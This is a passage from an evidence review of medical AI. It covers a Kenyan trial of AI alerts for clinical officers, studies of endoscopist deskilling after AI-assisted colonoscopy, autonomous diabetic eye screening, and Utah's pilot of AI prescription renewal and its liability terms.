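The two figures can show opposite effects if the AI group has more patients from clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each of two clinics.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 7 of 700 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 300 (4%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |
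| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

AI does better at both clinics but worse overall because more of its patients went to clinic B, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

The real trial had similar imbalances. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the group without AI and 90 in the AI group, while the Zimmerman clinic had 401 without AI and 1,088 with it. The researchers' statistical model allowed each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate of the AI's effect.

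The result is still weak evidence of a benefit. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so that count is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Better notes at little cost

The trial found clearer gains in the officers' records. The physicians on its expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the notes, the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI.

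Some of this gain may reflect better written records rather than better care, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record and the panel may partly have been grading the AI's text. More specific checks found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics and malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, though some of these checks covered small groups.

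The AI cost about four cents per patient, not counting building and maintaining the system. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, which would more than cover the four cents. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the saving needs confirmation.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not reduce the number of officers a clinic needs or let them see more patients. In the earlier study, visits with AI took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The two studies may have measured time differently, or officers in the trial may have spent less time on the alerts because the researchers added no incentives to use them.

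### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel considered 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues' chart of these decisions shows where the officers and the panel disagreed.

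| Officer's response | Alerts | Panel thought it justified | Panel thought it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

Officers were rarely wrong when they fully followed an alert. When they rejected one, the panel agreed with them in only 18 of 232 cases. In terms of the override formula in the previous section, they rejected far more good advice than bad.

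The panel may have been too hard on the officers, because it judged the record rather than the patient. An officer may know that a patient can't afford a test, or may have done an examination without writing it down. In the earlier study, one officer complained that prescribing injections triggered red alerts even when the notes said the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri finds the AI's recommendations helpful about half the time, though she seldom finds them wrong. Such cases could explain some of the 716 responses, but probably not most.

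Clinicians who followed every alert would still have made many errors. In the earlier study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final signal for the diagnosis was red and in 21% of those where it was green.

### Why patients did no better

One explanation is that treatment failures were too rare for the trial to detect a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If AI reduced failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that would take more than 80,000 patients under the trial's assumptions. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

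This arithmetic is correct, so the trial is weak evidence against a modest benefit. But it isn't evidence of one, and the results make it unlikely that the AI check halved failures.

Another explanation is that officers followed too little of the advice. The red-alert review and the larger fall in errors after Penda began coaching both support this. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it. However, patients' recovery hardly differed in the earlier study even though Penda coached officers for most of it, so better compliance might improve the notes more than patients' health.

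The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at mostly the same clinics. Some officers in the group without AI Consult may have just spent 11 weeks using it, and would have kept what they learned. That would make the AI look less useful than it is.

The explanation that best fits both studies is that most errors in primary care don't affect how a patient feels two weeks later. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham statement that many common illnesses clear up on their own. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call weren't feeling better.

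Those errors could still do harm later. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years afterwards. If Njeri had missed the boy's heart defect, his cold would probably still have cleared up within 14 days, and a trial like this one might have counted his treatment as a success. A longer trial in patients at higher risk would better test whether the improved decisions benefit patients.

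### What the trial can't show about AI alone

No group in the trial received care from AI alone. The trial therefore can't show whether AI alone would have worked better than officers with AI, or whether the officers prevented more harm by rejecting bad advice than they caused by ignoring good advice.

The AI relied on what the officers had asked, examined and written down, so its better ratings on the red alerts don't mean it should have been in charge. The panel approved of 92% of its advice and only 28% of the officers' responses, but the AI couldn't listen to the boy's heart, for example, only prompt Njeri to check it. Korom and colleagues describe safety incidents in which the AI couldn't have helped because the officer never recorded the necessary detail.

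The closest evidence on AI working alone in Kenya comes from written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with 51 doctors, most of them early in their careers, on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. On a five-point scale for accuracy and expert knowledge, the LLMs' average scores ranged from 4.25 to 4.73, while the doctors averaged 2.76.

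The comparison's design favoured the LLMs. The researchers told the LLMs to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, while the doctors wrote by hand as if advising a nurse. The doctors' median answer was 100 words, and the LLMs' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the result as support for replacing clinicians.

The Nature Medicine trial had no group treated by doctors either, so it can't show whether AI brings clinical officers closer to a doctor's standard. That question matters for the argument that AI lets less-trained workers do expert work.

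## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Some of the Kenyan officers may have learned from the AI's alerts. But a doctor who relies on AI can also get worse at working without it. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly on the way out.

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes those she finds. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. The software is assistive because the endoscopist decides what to do about each area it marks.

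Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that colonoscopies miss about 26% of adenomas. Each extra percentage point in the detection rate is associated with roughly 3% fewer cancers between examinations.

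### What the software adds while it is on

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. ENDO-AID, a program made by Olympus, raised the detection rate by 26% in relative terms, and two competing programs raised it by 15% and 18%.

Experienced doctors seem to gain less. In a German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners with more than ten years' experience found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,356 people at Taiwanese hospitals where detection was already high. They found a clear gain in only one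 subgroup, and that gain came from tiny adenomas.

The benefit to patients is also uncertain. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and doctors who use the software remove 11% to 39% more harmless growths.

### The Polish study

Four Polish endoscopy centres installed the AI software ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and then had it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before installation with those performed without it in the three months after.

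The comparison covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 patients. Before they had the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, according to Fortune (2025). Each doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

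### Whether AI caused the fall

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 during the study period. The doctors weren't necessarily busier, since these patients replaced people coming for screening, but patients from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

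Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software was introduced. They could not fully adjust for the reason for each examination, because it was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The results with the software on give another reason for doubt. On those days the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If ENDO-AID had raised their earlier rate by the usual 26%, they would have found adenomas in about 36% of patients. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with AI and without it, or the doctors may have looked less carefully even when the software was on. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and the gap between 25.3% and 28.4%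 may itself be due to chance.

If the doctors did get worse, many trials of the software have a flawed comparison, because their control groups often consist of patients whose doctors use AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials could come from worse performance in the control group. In Poland, AI appeared to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate when compared with colonoscopies done without it in the same months, but both rates were lower than the rate before AI was introduced.

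The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their starting rate was unusually high, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever happens in between.

Even if AI was the cause, "loss of skill" may be the wrong description. A doctor with 27 years' experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially when she still does almost half of her colonoscopies without AI. It seems more likely that she concentrates less once she is used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on.

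It isn't clear that patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas, which are large or have features closer to cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The study is good evidence that detection without AI fell at these centres, but weak evidence that AI was responsible. The researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating" in their published reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

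### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial tested the same idea with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth from the lining) of at least 5 mm.

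| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors showed no improvement in detection with the software and no decline after it was removed. The data are compatible with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of detection after removal, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% looks unlikely in this group.

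The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is removed, which would fit a lapse in concentration. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, and the drop in detection among the Polish doctors may have been mostly in those, since their detection of advanced adenomas didn't change.

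*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese hospital that had put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists.

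This is closer to the Polish situation, because the doctors kept switching between AI and no AI. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from one hospital and that the team included developers of the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a different worry, that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. Distraction might explain some missed adenomas, but it is hard to believe that it made experienced doctors overlook half of all cancers. The patients weren't assigned at random, so it is more likely that sicker patients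 ended up in the rooms without AI.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

A trainee who starts with AI might never develop the skill that an experienced doctor could lose. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling". In a letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that endoscopists will learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps.

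Trainees are also the people the software helps most. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of trainees and less experienced endoscopists, with 3,158 patients, and found that AI raised adenoma detection by 17% in relative terms. But none of the trials tested the doctors afterwards without the software, so they can't show whether anyone learned anything.

One study did test doctors afterwards, and its result contradicts the worry. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had not. In each doctor's first 1,000 independent colonoscopies, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because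 they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully.

This study is weaker than its 6,000 patients make it look because it compares only three people with three others. A five-point difference between groups that small could come from talent or from who taught them.

The results for the Norwegian trainees are no clearer. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection without AI was about the same at the end as at the start. But by the end they had been in the study for about two years on average, and one might expect trainees to improve over that time anyway. The lack of improvement could therefore reflect a loss of skill. Three of the seven trainees also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

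Many American trainees already use the software. In the survey *Training future endoscopists*, nearly 82% agreed that every training programme should offer it, though most thought trainees should wait until at least their second year to use it.

### Why both sides cite the Polish study

Medical Economics reports that the JAMA essay in favour of AI alone cites deskilling among endoscopists. Those who want doctors to stay in charge cite the same finding as a reason to keep them in practice.

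A doctor who checks an AI's work is useful only if she can recognise its mistakes. In the earlier formula for a doctor's review, *r* is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects. If working with AI makes her less observant, *r* falls and her review is worth less. An arrangement that helps patients in its first year could therefore be useless by its tenth, even if the software doesn't change. This weakens the case for making assistance permanent.

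But if the AI did the whole task, the endoscopist would get no practice, and then nobody could take over when it failed. In colonoscopy, full replacement is still theoretical because a person has to steer the camera, so the realistic choice is whether that person works with the software on.

That depends partly on how often she has to work without it. Suppose AI raises detection from 28.4% to 35.8%, as the pooled trials of ENDO-AID imply, but detection without it falls to 22.4%. Patients as a group still gain if the software is on for at least 45% of colonoscopies. If AI adds only 1.6 points, as in the German trial, it has to be on for at least 79%. A brief outage wouldn't matter much by this measure. But suppose an endoscopist spends two days a week at a clinic without the software. Using it on the other three would still help her patients overall if it added as much as in the pooled trials,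 but would do more harm than good if it added only 1.6 points. If AI caused the whole Polish fall, including the low rate on days when it was on, patients there would have done better without it.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the finding is no reason to retreat from AI. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on something else, as happened with calculators. That is a reasonable hope, but the Polish figures do not show what the endoscopists gained in exchange.

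### Remedies

The most popular proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for working doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees, and *Authors’ Reply* (Ortiz-Prado, 2026) supports similar exercises for medical students. In the Polish study, though, endoscopists worked without AI in 47% of colonoscopies after the software arrived, far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection still fell. Either practice alone isn't enough or AI didn't cause the fall. The Japanese doctors had a similar amount of practice and showed no decline, but no trial has compared doctors who get such practice with doctors who don't.

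Another proposal is for hospitals to monitor doctors' detection rates before, during and after introducing AI, and to consider withdrawing the AI if performance suffers. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out this position for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. The society relied on expert opinion because its search found no prospective studies. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should record performance with and without AI separately, since a good combined figure can hide a poor result in either condition.

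Testing individual doctors for a loss of skill is sensible but slow. A hospital would need about 820 of a doctor's colonoscopies without AI from before the software arrived, and another 820 from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish study averaged 76 per doctor, before and after combined. A hospital could get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it wouldn't learn which of them needed help. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas would be quicker, though a doctor who knows she is being tested will probably concentrate harder than usual.

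The remaining proposal is for the AI to give its opinion only after the clinician has given hers. Wu recommends this for trainee radiologists, so that they compare their reasoning with the software's instead of following it. This order is easy to arrange with an X-ray, which stays on the screen. It may also reduce accuracy only slightly, since clinicians in the later GPT-4 trial did almost as well when the AI gave its opinion second as when it went first.

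In colonoscopy, the camera has moved on by the time the AI flags something, so the doctor has to go back. Sinonquel, Eelbode and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical consequences of computer-aided colorectal polyp detection*, tested a similar arrangement in 946 patients. The endoscopist couldn't see the software's marks, but a second observer could, and asked for another look when the software had found something the endoscopist hadn't. This led to the detection of 86 extra polyps, mostly smaller than 5 mm, and raised the adenoma detection rate by 1.1 percentage points. Procedures took 6.6 minutes (43%) longer, and each one needed an extra person in the room.

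The trial did not test whether the endoscopists kept their skills. Altal and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, in which researchers would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI and then test them all during a period without it.

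## AI that acts without a clinician: eye screening and prescription renewal

Eye screening and prescription renewal can be automated more fully than colonoscopy, which needs a person to steer the camera. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading the images. In Utah, a chatbot from the New York company Doctronic judges whether to renew prescriptions, under an agreement that lets doctors withdraw from the decision in stages.

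### How the eye test works

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. People often don't notice it until it threatens their sight, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations for anyone with diabetes. Many patients miss them, partly because an examination usually means a separate trip to an eye specialist.

IDx-DR lets patients have the test at the clinic where they already get their diabetes care. An assistant photographs both retinas, and the software gives a result within minutes. Patients with more than mild retinopathy should see a specialist, and those with a negative result should be tested again in a year. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

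Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software at ten US primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They compared its results with a specialist reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with full results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (90%). The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% for these two rates in advance.

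At those rates, if a clinic tests 1,000 people and 100 have the disease, the software refers 87 of the 100, along with about 94 people who don't have it. The 13 it misses are told to come back in a year. Specialists see about 181 patients instead of 1,000, and nearly half of those patients have the disease.

Works in Progress reports that the software can be used only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and that the photographs must meet a minimum resolution. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software has to stop and refer the patient to an eye professional. It looks for only one disease, so a negative result doesn't rule out others, such as glaucoma.

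### Liability, payment and uptake

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's mistakes and will reimburse a clinic for damages from a wrong classification if the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. The promise doesn't cover a clinic that tests someone outside those conditions, which gives clinics a reason to follow them.

Payment took longer. The test got its own billing code, CPT 92229, in 2021, and Medicare set a national rate the next year. Medicare's fees normally include an amount for the doctor's work, but this test involves no such work, so its fee covers only the clinic's costs.

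Few clinics at first let AI screen for retinopathy in place of a clinician, even with permission, a billing code and an indemnity. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found 15,097 claims for AI retinopathy tests between January 2018 and June 2023. Their database didn't cover every American, but about 38 million people in the US have diabetes, so the share tested this way must have been tiny. A clinic has to buy a camera and find staff time, which probably pays only if it sees many patients with diabetes.

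### Effects on specialists and on access

In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues measured how the software affects a specialist's output (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). They randomly assigned 105 days at an eye clinic to one of two arrangements. On 51 days, patients with diabetes took the AI test first, and those with a negative result could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. On the other 54 days, the clinic didn't use the AI's diagnosis.

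The clinic completed 1.59 diabetes visits per specialist hour with the AI and 1.14 without it, a gain of 40%. Each visit took 28% less of the specialist's time, so the clinic would need 40% more patients to keep its specialists as busy. Bangladesh is short of eye specialists, so clinics there could probably fill the freed time easily. A rich country where most patients already attend their examinations might need fewer specialist hours instead.

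The trial took place at one clinic and measured the number of visits, not how much sight was saved. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the software. But a gain of this kind is unsurprising if the specialist no longer sees people with healthy retinas.

Better access is the larger benefit for patients. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) studied 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21. They offered the AI test on the spot to half of them and referred the others to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI test completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred. Of the 25 whom the AI flagged, 16 (64%) then saw a specialist.

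An imperfect test can get more patients to a specialist than a more accurate one that many people skip. If the software is as sensitive in young people as it was in adults, and 64% of those it flags see a specialist, about 56 of every 100 young people with the disease would see one. With ordinary referral, about 22 would, even if the specialists never missed a case.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller effect among more than 17,000 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI than at those that didn't. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell slightly elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than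 the trial in young people because the study didn't assign clinics at random and the pandemic disrupted care in those years.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah has an office that can waive state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, it announced that Doctronic would be the first company in the country whose AI could legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

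*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for automated prescription renewal. The patient proves her identity, uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The software checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It passes doubtful cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

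The list has about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out injections and controlled drugs such as opioids. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4, with a free video visit if the AI declines the request.

The table also shows a later Utah pilot, in which the company Nolla Health lets AI write first-time prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages in which doctors' review shrinks.

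| Review by doctors | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Afterwards, a monthly sample | 5% to 10% of renewals | 10%, plus every escalation or side effect |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with the AI in 95% of cases and no patient suffers a serious adverse event. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds.

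Published accounts of Doctronic's stages conflict. Medical Economics puts the first stage at 250 renewals for each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check 10% of cases in the second stage, which would be about 100 of those 1,000 patients rather than all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the signed version may be out of date.

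### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

Utah agreed not to discipline Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal merely for relying on the AI. The state did not limit patients' right to sue.

Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims, and proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

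Digital Diagnostics offers an indemnity with its product, whereas Utah had to press Doctronic to drop a disclaimer. When a state waives licensing rules, it removes one of the usual checks on bad care, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more.

### Results so far

In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate.

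The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so his opinion could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer test would also have him review some of the renewals the first doctor had approved. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% standard on the doctors' combined opinion, but not on the first doctor's alone.

The figures also show roughly what the doctors' review adds. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second agreed with the AI on about six of those. The review therefore delayed about six renewals that another doctor considered sound, to stop three that both doubted. That could still be worthwhile, since a short delay usually does less harm than the wrong heart drug.

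The AI seems to err towards caution. When it passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor thought the referral was unnecessary 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save doctors' time, but results from the cautious version would be a poor guide to how safe the new version is.

About three months in, Utah said in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because doctors were approving every renewal and the numbers are small. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in 1,000. Even 1,250 patients without serious harm would only rule out a rate above about 2.4 in 1,000.

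Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

### The objections

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it. The board's head, the family physician Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

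The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had consulted clinicians before the launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This addresses the concern about immediate harm but not about later stages. In June the American College of Physicians wrote that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

How much of that chance the AI would lose depends on how doctors handle renewals now. According to the state's memorandum, covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. But the memorandum also notes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

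Utah considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or give the patient a free video appointment. It decided to recommend these steps and let patients decline, because about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude them. That concern is reasonable, but people without a provider could have used the free appointment.

The memorandum's other argument is weaker. It says a full record would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memorandum itself cites kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of what a full record would show. It also proposes requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

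The licensing board's criticisms led to changes. The state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drug list and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each refill. In a later presentation, the state reported that one drug had been removed.

Doctronic justifies the pilot by pointing to people who stop taking their medicines, which it blames for 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as having no refills left or being unable to afford the drug. Quick renewals help people who have run out of refills but do little about the price, so they could prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths a year.

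Renewals are mostly a chore for doctors, and handing them to AI would free time for visits. Oskowitz, whose plans go beyond renewals, told the Associated Press that AI could take over many routine tasks and let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today. Unless the number of patients grew to match, that would mean far fewer doctors.

### Where the pilots stand

Seven months into the programme, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the AI was assisting them, even though the state's announcement called it autonomous. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9, 2026.

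In October, Utah approved three more pilots in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state's presentation mentions about 40 further proposals.

### Why AI alone is still rare

One barrier is the FDA's stricter standard for AI that works alone. According to Works in Progress, the maker of an assistive imaging tool need only show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will reject images it can't handle. Retraining the software requires new approval, so autonomous products tend to lag behind the best AI.

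Doctronic has avoided this route so far by treating its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told the Associated Press that the company had entered an area the FDA regulates, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). As a result, IDx-DR had to pass a trial with preset targets before clinics could use it alone, while Doctronic is gathering its evidence from customers.

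Malpractice insurance is another barrier. Standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that wants AI to work alone must therefore carry the risk itself or have the maker carry it, as Digital Diagnostics does.

Health insurers' payments are mostly based on a clinician doing the work, though the billing code for eye screening is an exception. Doctronic and Nolla avoid this problem by charging patients directly. Their prices, $4 for a renewal or $4.99 a month for acne treatment, are low enough for many people to pay without insurance. Direct payment would not work for an expensive test.

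### Laws that require a person

Some states require a person to stay in charge of certain decisions. An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling but can't let it treat clients or make therapeutic decisions. The ban applies even to software that performs well in trials.

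California's law is narrower. Since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified clinician may refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that a patient doesn't need it. Health insurers can still let software approve requests.

Doctronic's rules look similar, since the AI can approve a renewal by itself but must pass a doubtful case to a person. But an insurer's mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken renewal can injure the patient. Letting software approve requests but not refuse them therefore protects patients in insurance decisions but puts them at risk in prescription renewal.

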